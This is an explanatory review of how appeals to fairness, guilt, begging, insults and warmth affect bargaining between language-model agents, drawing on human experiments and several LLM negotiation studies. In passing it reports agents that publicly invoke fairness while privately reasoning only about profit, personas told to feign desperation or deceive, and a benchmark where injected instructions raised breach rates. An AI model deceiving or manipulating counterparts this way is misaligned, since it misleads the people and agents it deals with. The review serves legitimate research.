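# Appeals to fairness, guilt and social pressure in bargaining between language models

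## What these appeals are and how their effect is measured

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal settle how to divide the gain. Companies and individuals now hand some of this work to large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Someone who uses a model as a bargaining agent writes a prompt telling it what to buy or sell and within what limits. The model then exchanges messages and offers with the other side, which may also be a model. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*).

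Besides making offers, language models that bargain with each other call a price fair, complain of greed, plead that their side cannot bear the loss, or criticise the opponent's conduct. A norm-based appeal is a message that presses the other side by citing what is fair, decent or expected, and that offers nothing in exchange. It is hard to establish whether such appeals matter, partly because talking about fairness, making fair offers and yielding to someone else's talk of fairness are separate behaviours. For example, a model can praise even splits while demanding nine tenths of the gain, or concede as soon as it is criticised without ever mentioning fairness itself.

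### Four kinds of appeal

An equal-split appeal argues for a division on the grounds that it is even or meets in the middle: "We are 20 apart, so let's each move 10 and call it fair." An accusation of unfairness targets the other side's offer or conduct: "That price is greedy, and you know it." A guilt appeal tries to make the listener feel responsible for the speaker's need or loss: "If you hold to that figure, I will have to let two people go before Christmas." Moral criticism extends from the offer to the character of the person who made it: "A decent business would not treat a small supplier like this." Such criticism is the plainest form of social pressure, which works through approval and disapproval. Praise can also apply this pressure ("I knew you would be reasonable about this").

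A norm-based appeal leaves all the payoffs unchanged, whereas other ways of pressing an opponent change what the opponent stands to get, or purport to. "Lower the price or I go elsewhere" is a threat, which ties a refusal to a consequence. "The same machine sells for 95 across town" is a factual argument, and if it is true, the listener should revise their estimate of what the deal is worth. "Deliver this week and I will pay 5 more" is a trade.

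Real messages mix these freely. The line about letting two people go contains a factual claim, and "a fair price, given what others charge" is mostly a claim about the market. A reproach can also convey information it doesn't state. People concede more to angry opponents than to happy ones, which the psychologists Gerben Van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead attribute to an angry negotiator seeming to have less room to concede. If so, an accusation of unfairness may work as a veiled threat to walk away, and even a listener who cares only about money could have good reason to heed it.

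### The vocabulary, and what "the middle" means

A party's reservation value is the worst price or share that it should accept. It depends on the party's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal, often called its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Suppose a seller's cost is 80, a buyer values the item at 120, and neither can deal with anyone else. Their reservation values are then 80 and 120. The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates over both reservation values. Here it is 40 at any price between 80 and 120, and the price determines only how the two parties split it. At a price *p*, the seller's share of the surplus is (*p* − 80)/40. If the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 110, the buyer's reservation value would fall to 110 and the surplus to 30.

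Now suppose that the seller asks 140, the buyer offers 90, and the seller proposes to meet in the middle at 115. Each side moves by 25, so both could describe the offer as even, but the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5, which gives the seller 87.5% of the surplus. The seller's opening demand of 140 was never a possible price, since a buyer with a value of 120 would lose money at 140, yet it still raised the midpoint. Every unit that the seller adds to the opening demand raises the midpoint by half a unit, and the buyer can lower it in the same way by opening with a lower offer.

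| Seller's figure | Buyer's figure | Midpoint | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (opening demand) | 90 (opening offer) | 115 | 35 | 5 |
| 120 (lower demand) | 90 (same offer) | 105 | 25 | 15 |
| 140 (opening demand) | 60 (lower offer) | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 (cost) | 120 (value) | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows both divide the surplus equally, but the third does so only because the midpoint between 140 and 60 happens to be 100. Only the last row starts from the two reservation values, and a party needs to know both to halve the surplus on purpose. In most negotiations each side knows only its own value and has reason to misstate it, and someone reading the transcript doesn't know both either. The words "let's split the difference" are the same in every row, so a count of equal-split appeals doesn't show whether the speaker was offering an equal division.

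The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. An appeal can move the deal rate and the surplus share in opposite directions. For example, suppose a seller who insists on 115 as the fair middle closes half of its negotiations, while a seller who proposes 100 closes 95%. The average gain is the deal rate times the surplus share times the total surplus, which is fixed at 40 here. The insistent seller gains 17.5 on average and the other gains 19, even though the insistent seller's surplus share is much larger (87.5% compared with 50%).

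A less obvious problem is that surplus share is defined only when the parties reach a deal. If accusations drive off the most stubborn opponents, the accuser's average share rises even though no one has conceded anything. If pleading rescues deals at poor prices, the pleader's average share falls while its total earnings rise. This distortion can be larger when more negotiations fail. In Liang and Xu's main experiments, agents agreed 98.9% of the time, which leaves little room for it. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), by contrast, only 11.1% of runs ended in agreement when a buyer with a neutral persona bargained in English with a seller under no urgency. A surplus share computed from those few deals would describe only the cases in which both sides were easy to please.

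### What people do

Economists and psychologists studied fairness in bargaining for decades before language models began to bargain. Their simplest experiment is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest possible amount. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, reports that offers in that study averaged 37% of the sum and that 7 of 21 proposers offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers.

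Later experiments confirmed this. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that an equal split is the most common offer, that responders often reject offers below a third, and that the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero for offers below a fifth. A proposer therefore earns most by offering between 40% and 50%, because a lower offer leaves the proposer a larger share but is accepted less often.

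Players don't talk in the standard ultimatum game, so it measures fair offers and the refusal of unfair ones, and even the fair offers are doubtful evidence of fair-mindedness. Falk describes a variant by Bolton and Zwick in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. In the last five rounds of that game, every proposer made the offer that pure self-interest predicts. Much of the generosity in the ordinary game therefore seems to come from fear of rejection. What people regard as equal also depends on the circumstances. Güth and Kocher recount that when Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and offers settled near one third. People were still dividing the money proportionally, but they now took into account what each side had paid.

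That flexibility matters more because the two sides use it differently. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other played the defendant. They had thirty minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed, a judge's award that neither had seen would apply. Before bargaining, each student guessed the award. Their guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. The researchers also asked the students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Of these pairs, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the rest. In the group's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect;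 they expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this line of experiments, along with a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and concludes that self-serving judgements of fairness are an important cause of failed negotiations. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that costly strikes in a bargaining task lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their role before reading the case settled less often than people who learned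 it afterwards. But the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction.

If the bias is real, it is a reason to doubt that accusations of unfairness help the accuser. The accused party has often read the same facts and sincerely reached a different figure, so they may take the accusation as proof that the accuser is acting in bad faith. But none of these experiments varied what the parties said to each other, so this is a guess about how messages work, based on evidence about beliefs.

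The best human evidence on the effect of messages comes from *Supplication and Appeasement in Conflict and Negotiation* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2006). In the first experiment, 84 students sold a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer who was really a computer program. The buyer made the same six offers to everyone. After three of the rounds, the student also saw a note in which the buyer announced the next offer and, in four of the five conditions, expressed an emotion, such as "I am pretty disappointed about this". By the sixth round, the students' demands, out of a possible 760 points, were 422 against a worried buyer, 435 against a disappointed one, 492 against one who expressed no emotion, 527 against a regretful one and 573 against a guilty one.

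The buyer in this experiment expressed guilt, and students conceded less because the buyer seemed to owe them a concession. The first guilty note apologised for not having conceded more, which hinted at further concessions, so part of the effect may come from students simply expecting a better price. A guilt appeal tries to make the listener feel guilty, and its closest equivalent here is an expression of disappointment. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes two experiments by Lelieveld, Van Dijk and colleagues (2013) that fit this reading. Participants who reported more guilt made more generous offers when the opponent was disappointed, but not when the opponent was angry.

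Disappointment had limits as a tactic. In one experiment by Van Kleef and colleagues, students formed a worse impression of disappointed or worried buyers than of guilty or regretful ones. In a second experiment, only trusting people conceded more to a disappointed opponent than to a happy one.

### Three research designs

Researchers study what appeals do between language models by instructing an agent to use a tactic, counting the tactics that agents use unprompted, or removing or altering the messages.

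The most direct method is instruction, in which the researcher adds the tactic to one agent's prompt, runs the same negotiation with and without the addition, and compares the results. The NegotiationArena experiments did this by telling agents to beg or to insult. Because the researcher decides which agents get the instruction, a reliable difference in outcomes is an effect of the instruction, but not necessarily of the words the agent writes. A model told to play a desperate seller will probably write desperate messages and also drop its price. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* found that strong urgency on the seller's side raised the agreement rate from 50.0% to 79.9%, but the deal rate alone isn't enough to tell the effect of what urgent sellers wrote from the effect of what they conceded. This distinction may not matter to an agent's owner, who can only choose the prompt,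 but it is essential for determining whether a model yields to an appeal. Instructing a model to use a tactic also doesn't show how often it would do so unasked.

To measure how often agents make these appeals, researchers run ordinary negotiations and count them. Some have agents declare their strategy at each turn. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) used this method on 8,999 turns and classed 17.1% of the declared strategies as emotional appeals and 0.6% as explicit logical argument, while 29.0% fitted no label. More often, researchers give the transcripts to a judge model, a language model that labels or scores other models' messages. Liang and Xu used one to look for what they call fairness claim mismatch, in which an agent appeals to fairness in public while its private reasoning is purely self-interested. The judge found it in 56.5% of 13,023 turns.

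Such a figure depends heavily on the definition used. Liang and Xu's label applies when an agent's message contrasts with its private reasoning. An agent told to earn a profit will naturally reason about profit, so the label may partly reflect the assigned task. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of a resource-sharing game, instead labels any use of fairness language to justify a plan, sincere or not. The two definitions could give very different counts for the same transcript.

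The judge adds errors of its own. Liang and Xu chose one from Anthropic, a company whose models they were not testing, which removes one conflict of interest. They still call the labels exploratory, because no human coders validated them. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of social-desirability bias in language models that label text, concludes that the models' behaviour materially distorts estimates of how common something is. Labels such as "greedy" or "guilt-tripping" are morally charged, which makes this bias likely. Results also depend on how the labelling prompt is worded. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which a few paraphrases of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. If a judge misses one appeal in five from every model, the totals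 are wrong but the ranking of models still holds. If it misses polite pressure more often than rude pressure, it undercounts appeals from polite models in particular, and the ranking becomes unreliable too.

Even a perfect count of appeals would not show whether they affect the deal. Agents may well complain most when a negotiation is going badly, in which case complaints would go with poor deals even if each complaint helped a little. Models that appeal often also differ from other models in many other ways. For example, when Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, the judge found fairness claim mismatch in 59.4% of the average Qwen buyer's turns and in 39.1% of the average OpenAI buyer's. Qwen buyers also took 70% of the surplus, against 40% for OpenAI buyers. But when Liang and Xu ran the same negotiations with numeric offers only, the buyer's share for Qwen3-Max, the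 strongest Qwen model, barely changed, from 91.4% to 91.0%, so its written messages do not explain its large share.

That second run removed the messages and kept everything else the same, so it can show the causal effect of language. Over all nine models, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% without messages, and the buyer's average share rose only slightly, from 53.5% to 54.8%. But individual models moved in opposite directions. Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 39.8% to 64.1% for the older GPT-4o-mini, so language had been helping the sellers in those pairs. For Gemini-3-Flash it fell from 51.4% to 45.9%, so language had been helping the buyers. Removing the messages takes away every appeal to fairness along with every deadline, bluff and hint about demand, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

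Altering the messages is a more precise method. The researcher keeps the offers fixed and changes only the words around them, as Van Kleef and colleagues did with their simulated buyer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain with institutions, does this for several tactics. The counterparty makes concessions on the same schedule as in the control condition, and only its language differs. Messages that pressed urgency changed the breach rate by one percentage point and messages that pressed authority did not change it, while messages with injected instructions raised it by 16 points. None of these is a norm-based appeal, but a line of moral criticism could be tested the same way.

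In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of rules decides the simulated counterpart's action and price, and a language model then puts them into words with a specified posture and tone, from constructive to tense. Under the default settings, the posture still correlates with the counterpart's type. Conciliatory counterparts who are making visible concessions tend to sound conciliatory, and aggressive ones who have conceded little tend to sound pressing late in the negotiation. A tested agent that responds to the tone may therefore be making a sensible inference about the next offer. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to assign the tone at random, so that a reproach came as often from a counterpart about to give way as from one about to hold firm.

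## Begging, insults and polite explanation on instruction

One experiment suggested that language models give way to opponents who beg or insult them. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a platform called NegotiationArena, had four models bargain with one another on it, and then instructed one side to beg or to insult its opponent. The models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few later experiments have tested begging so directly.

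### Three games and two prompts

In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. They have eight rounds to agree on a swap, and each tries to end with as many units as possible. Units of X and Y count equally and the two totals always add up to 60, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Two careful players would therefore agree only to one-for-one swaps.

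The ultimatum game is played over $100 and is longer than the classic version. The second player can make counteroffers, and both players can talk. In the buyer-seller game, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer values the object at 60, but each knows only its own figure. An equal split of the surplus of 20 means a price of 50.

On each turn, an agent writes its reasoning, which the software hides from the opponent, and then a message and a formal offer. An agent wins a game if it comes out ahead of its opponent. The win rate leaves out ties, including games without a deal, while the average payoff covers every game.

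Before instructing models to behave in a particular manner, Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of different models. The ranges below cover each model's results against the other three.

| Model | Exchange, moving second: win rate | Exchange: average gain in units | Ultimatum, moving first: win rate | Ultimatum: average dollars kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69–76% | 0.57 to 1.38 | 88–100% | 49.7 to 60.4 |
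| Claude 2.1 | 72–84% | 1.65 to 2.45 | 95–100% | 61.2 to 67.8 |
| Claude 2 | 63–85% | 1.53 to 2.08 | 97–100% | 49.7 to 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23–40% | −0.48 to 0.82 | 77–97% | 54.5 to 60.0 |

In the ultimatum game, moving first mattered more than which model was playing. The two GPT models mostly opened by offering about $50, while the Claude models' opening offers clustered around $10 and $50. In the buyer-seller game, GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and getting 95% of the surplus.

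Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-4 on both sides in their experiment on manner, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT-3.5 would have reacted the same way. The first player had no special instructions, and the second had either none or one of two additions to its prompt. One was: "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more resources." The other was to be cunning and sly, and included the lines: "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." Each version played 80 games of each kind. Begging of this sort is close to a guilt appeal. Insults are a form of social pressure, though the instruction was to humiliate the opponent, not to criticize it on moral grounds.

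### What begging and insults earned

The largest change came in the ultimatum game. Without a prompt about its manner, the second player almost never got more than half of the money. When told to insult its opponent, it won 82% of the games that had a winner. Yet its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the instruction, because some games ended with no deal, which paid zero. In one game that Bianchi and colleagues quote, the insulting agent got $65. If that was typical of its successes, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its games ended with nothing.

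Begging apparently did better, but the evidence is thin. According to the abstract, agents that feigned desperation earned 20% more against standard GPT-4. The abstract doesn't name the game, and the body of the paper shows the payoffs only as bars without numbers. The gain can hardly come from the buyer-seller game. A buyer who pays 41 already earns 19, and to earn 20% more it would have to pay about 37, which is less than the object cost the seller. The resource exchange game doesn't fit well either, because a fifth of GPT-4's usual gain there is at most 0.3 of a unit, which is smaller than the margins of error on those gains (0.5 to 0.8). The ultimatum game is a plausible source, since 20% more than $49 would be about $59. But this is an inference, and Bianchi and colleagues don't report how often the begging agents failed to get a deal.

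The paper reports that both manners raised win rates and payoffs in all three games, but its other results don't quite support this. Insults left the average payoff in the ultimatum game about the same, and the win rate in the buyer-seller game couldn't rise because GPT-4 already won every time as the buyer.

### The offers changed along with the words

The prompts changed the buyers' offers as well as their tone. In one buyer-seller game, a begging buyer wrote that its funds were limited and asked the seller to come down to 45. An insulting buyer called the seller's pricing laughable and opened at 10. GPT-4's counteroffers tended to fall near the average of the last two proposals. If the seller asks 60, a bid of 45 puts that average at 52.5 and a bid of 10 puts it at 35, below the seller's cost. The lower bid could have moved the price even without the insult.

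The same problem affects the 82% win rate. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 without a manner prompt reasoned privately that half of the money was a very generous opening offer, and accepted it. The insulting agent scorned an offer of half and demanded at least $70. It got more because it refused to stop at $50, and an agent that refused politely might have got just as much. Bianchi and colleagues didn't include a polite agent told to hold out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the insult from the effect of the refusal.

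GPT-4 also gave ground to opponents who applied no pressure. Bianchi and colleagues found that a GPT-4 buyer who valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost answered the seller's opening price with a *higher* one in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. They suspect that GPT-4 believed it had to meet in the middle for a negotiation to succeed. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split. GPT-3.5 asked for "a more balanced split" in which both would contribute $50, although it had no money to contribute. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake but still raised its offer to $60 and eventually to $70. GPT-3.5 gained more from this confused request than the player who used insults did in the game that ended at $65.

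With a listener this accommodating, a rise in payoff after begging is weak evidence that the begging itself was persuasive.

### Polite explanation and the split of ten tokens

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the wording separately from the offer. One copy of GPT-4 proposed how to divide ten tokens, and another accepted or refused. Binkyte set the split at 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3 (proposer's share first) and told the proposer to be respectful or dismissive and to justify the split clearly or barely at all. These two variables come from organisational psychology, which calls respectful treatment *interpersonal fairness* and adequate explanation *informational fairness*. The receiver's prompt described the project as either collaborative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 resulting conditions five times.

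| Proposer's manner | 5:5, collaborative | 5:5, competitive | 6:4, collaborative | 6:4, competitive | 7:3, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear reason | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Respectful, vague or no reason | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Dismissive, clear reason | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Dismissive, vague or no reason | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

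The size of the split mattered most. Receivers accepted 33 of 40 equal splits and 3 of 40 offers at 6:4. They rejected every 7:3 offer, even those made politely or with an explanation.

Wording outweighed the split in some cases. Receivers accepted all 20 of the equal splits that were proposed respectfully, but refused 7 of the 20 that were proposed with contempt. One of the refused proposals read, in part, "I'm getting 5 tokens and you're getting 5 tokens. End of discussion." The receiver said it refused mainly because the proposal lacked a justification and its tone was disrespectful. Other receivers objected that the proposer had left no room for discussion.

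The seven refusals are a small sample, and they came from only five different messages. Binkyte's list of refused equal splits includes two of the proposals twice, once in the collaborative setting and once in the competitive one. A receiver that refused one of these messages in one setting would probably refuse it in the other too.

Receivers also scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for respect and for explanation. Respectful proposals averaged between 4.2 and 5 for respect, depending on the condition, and dismissive ones between 1.8 and 2.8. Clear explanations averaged between 3.8 and 5. Vague ones averaged between 1.6 and 2.6 when the split was equal, but exactly 1 in every condition with an unequal split. Receivers seem to have thought an equal split needed less explanation than an unequal one.

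The proposers' reasons complicate the comparison. In the three 6:4 offers that receivers accepted, the proposer justified its larger share by citing its tasks or responsibilities, and the receivers replied that the division was fair given the work each side would do. If the claim about workload is true, 6:4 may be the proportional split. Güth and Tietz's proposers, who had paid more for their role, kept more of the money on similar grounds. So the receivers who accepted 6:4 relied on an unverified claim about workload, which is a different weakness from yielding to politeness.

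Giving a reason could also make an offer less acceptable. One dismissive proposer justified an equal split by saying that it would handle the most complex and critical operations. A receiver refused, citing "the assumption that my role is less important". This may be why, in the collaborative setting, receivers accepted all five rude proposals that gave little or no reason but only three of the five that included an explanation. With five runs per condition, the difference may equally be due to chance.

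A larger weakness is that the receivers were told to judge the message. The prompt that Binkyte prints for the competitive setting instructs them to assess the clarity of the justification and the respectfulness of the tone, and to accept or reject based on perceived fairness. A receiver that turns down five tokens because of a rude message is following these instructions closely. The prompt also doesn't mention what the receiver would lose by refusing. In an ordinary negotiation, the listener loses something by refusing a good offer and isn't told to grade the speaker's manners. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can tell respect from explanation and act on both, but not that it would give up money over tone if its owner had simply asked it to get a good deal.

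Binkyte also concludes that tone matters more in collaborative settings and explanation more in competitive ones. That conclusion is based on a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. But regressions on the same data gave explanation more weight than tone in both settings, and the sample is too small to show which analysis is right.

### What models do without the instruction

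Instructing models to beg or insult doesn't show how often they would do so unasked. An instruction to beg also tends to produce a caricature. GPT-4, told to act desperate, promised to be "forever grateful" for a few ZUP, the game's invented currency. A quieter plea might have worked better or not at all.

The objection is weaker for the listener. In NegotiationArena, the listener had no instructions about manner, so its concessions were its ordinary behaviour. This matters to anyone who sends an agent to negotiate, because the other side can easily add a line about begging to its own agent's prompt. The objection is stronger against Binkyte's experiment, in which both agents had instructions about manner, one to adopt a manner and the other to judge it.

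Some appeals arise without prompting. Bianchi and colleagues print a game in which two copies of Claude 2.1 divided $100. The first offered an even split. The second replied that it would be fair for it to get $60, since the first had started with all the money. The first answered that $55 was "more fair", and they settled on $57, which the first also called fair. When the sum was $1,000,000, the first player opened with $10,000. The second asked for "a more equitable split" of half and then for a quarter, but the first went no higher than $150,000 in the printed exchange. The players thus called three different divisions of the $100 fair, and the appeal to equity in the larger game drew a concession but left the player who made it with far less than half. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how often such appeals occur.

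Models of 2026 also make emotional requests without being told to, and they flatter even more often. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, gratitude and rapport accounted for 35.5% of the strategies that agents declared. But models probably seldom resort to outright humiliation unless prompted to, as they were in NegotiationArena.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated Binkyte's experiment on a newer model, or run the original begging and insulting prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest repeat. It reports 1,737 rounds of the same buyer-seller game with six older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. Each side was given one of seven personas. The desperate persona exaggerated its neediness and begged, and a control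 persona left the model as it was.

Desperate buyers won 61% of their games and paid 46.7 on average, while control buyers won 48% and paid 51.0. The difference in price is about a fifth of the surplus. It didn't come with fewer deals, since only 3% of the desperate buyers' games ended in a draw, compared with 8% for the control. Desperate sellers also won more often than control sellers, 44% against 33%, but both sold at the same average price of 47.5, so begging only changed how the sellers' gains were spread across games.

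The competitive persona partly fills a gap in NegotiationArena's design, because agents were told to push hard without being told to plead. Competitive buyers paid 46.4, about the same as desperate buyers, while competitive sellers got 56.0, far more than desperate sellers. In these results, begging worked at best as well as plain toughness. Jeon and colleagues' cunning persona did nearly as well as the competitive one in both roles, but it relied on deception, so its success is little evidence about the effect of insults.

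One sample game suggests how a plea can work. A begging seller opened at 80 against a competitive buyer, which noted in its private reasoning that the emotional appeal looked like a tactic it should ignore. Later the seller begged for 50, saying that it would otherwise default on its loans. The buyer accepted, reasoning that the seller's "emotional state suggests this is truly their bottom line", although the seller's cost was 40. The buyer showed no sympathy, but the plea still misled it because it treated the plea as information about the lowest price the seller would accept, much as people may do with an opponent's anger.

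Hostility has been less effective in later work. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers bargaining over 350 real products. They used five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and each model bargained with a copy of itself. In half of the games the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's cost, so at most half could end in a deal that respected both limits. Happy buyers closed 28.91% of their negotiations, neutral buyers 15.33%, sad buyers 6.35% and angry buyers 0.39%.

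Angry buyers rejected 87% of negotiations, even though sellers lowered their prices faster for them than for any other buyers. The buyer makes the final decision in this game, so these buyers may have just been acting out the anger in their prompt.

The sellers' emotions are a better guide to how a listener reacts. Against neutral buyers, neutral sellers closed 16.44% of negotiations and angry sellers 7.55%. Averaged over all buyers, angry sellers cut their prices almost twice as fast per round as neutral ones, so their low deal rate doesn't seem to come from stubborn pricing. In a competition that MIT Sloan describes, other agents also routinely walked away from a ruthless agent. Sad sellers closed 14.96%, close to the neutral rate, but they were instructed to be moderately flexible and weren't told to beg.

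## Warm and tough instructions in large negotiation trials

In Luca and colleagues' experiment, agents that the researchers had assigned to be angry closed few deals. In a much larger trial, hundreds of people chose how friendly or forceful their own agents should be.

### The MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a contest led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The format came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments in the 1980s, in which invited experts submitted strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, and all the strategies played each other. In the MIT contest, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The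 surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best.

In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The furniture negotiations were only about price. The contracts covered several issues, which the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the organisers told each one to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation beyond what was in its prompt.

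The researchers measured what an agent gained for itself, which they call value claimed. For furniture, this was the difference between the price and the agent's outside option, such as a used furniture store that would buy or sell the same item at a stated price. No deal counted as zero. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if there was no deal. Value created was the sum of both agents' points. Each agent also rated the fairness, relationship, outcome and process of the negotiation on a questionnaire from research on human negotiators. The researchers call an agent's average rating from its opponents *counterpart subjective value*.

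To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. These scores describe the instructions, not the messages the agents wrote. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic, and showing "nonjudgmental understanding" of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and advocating for one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious figure or using one's outside option as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect.

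### What warmth and dominance earned

Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how each outcome changed with an agent's two scores. The table converts their estimates into the effect of 50 extra points, half the scale. Average payoffs include failed negotiations. Effects in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Negotiation | Deal rate | Average payoff | 50 points more warmth: all negotiations | Warmth: deals only | 50 points more dominance: all negotiations | Dominance: deals only |
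|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Chair | 68% | $28 | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | (+26) | +28 |
| Rental | 63% | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | (−17) | (+10) |

Warmer agents earned more in all four negotiations because they closed more deals. For a chair negotiator with a dominance score of 50, the estimates imply that raising warmth from 0 to 50 would increase the deal rate from about 56% to 68%. But warmer agents got worse terms in the deals they closed, significantly so in three of the four negotiations.

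These effects are small in any single negotiation. The two scores together explain 1% or less of the variation in payoffs, so an agent's style barely predicts how its next negotiation will go. But the effects add up over the nearly 400 negotiations that each finalist played per scenario. The 226 points in the rental negotiation are slightly more than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores (208).

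Warmth was also associated with more value created, about 340 points more in the employment negotiation and 520 more in the rental one. This too came from closing more deals, since warmth had no significant effect on the joint total among completed deals. Dominance reduced that total slightly, by at most 17 points out of more than 4,000.

The satisfaction ratings follow the same pattern. Fifty points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by between a quarter and half a point, on averages of 4.4 to 5.1. Among completed deals, the effect was 0.02 of a point or less, and counterparts gave almost everyone the same rating, about 5.7. So the ratings mostly reflected whether there was a deal, and GPT-4o-mini doesn't seem to have rated opponents lower for being cold once it had agreed to their terms. Binkyte's receivers reacted much more strongly to tone, but their prompt told them to judge it.

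In Vaccaro and colleagues' main estimates, dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. They still conclude that dominance increases the risk of ending without a deal, but the evidence for this is less direct. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. In a supplementary analysis, dominance by one of the two sides lowered the deal rate in the table negotiation, but the other three negotiations showed no such effect. Overall, a lack of warmth lowered the deal rate far more than dominance did.

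The entrants seem to have drawn a different lesson. After the preliminary round, they received feedback on their agents' performance. The 157 who entered both rounds then made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

### Better terms and lower earnings

A cold agent can get better terms in its deals and still earn less overall, like a seller who loses sales by holding out for too high a price. In an invented example, two agents each enter 20 negotiations, and each deal creates a gain of 100 to divide.

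| Invented example | Deals out of 20 | Agent's gain per deal | Agent's average over all 20 | Opponents' average over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold agent | 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Warm agent | 15 | 48 | 36 | 39 |

To match the warm agent without closing more deals, the cold agent would have to keep 72 of every 100.

The cold agent's higher gain per deal may also come only from driving off stubborn opponents. Suppose ten of the opponents would leave 60 to any agent and the other ten would leave only 24. If the cold agent makes deals with only the first ten, and the warm agent makes deals with those ten and five of the others, their gains per deal are the 60 and 48 in the table. The "deals only" columns in the MIT results have the same problem, so we can't tell from them how much coldness moved any particular opponent.

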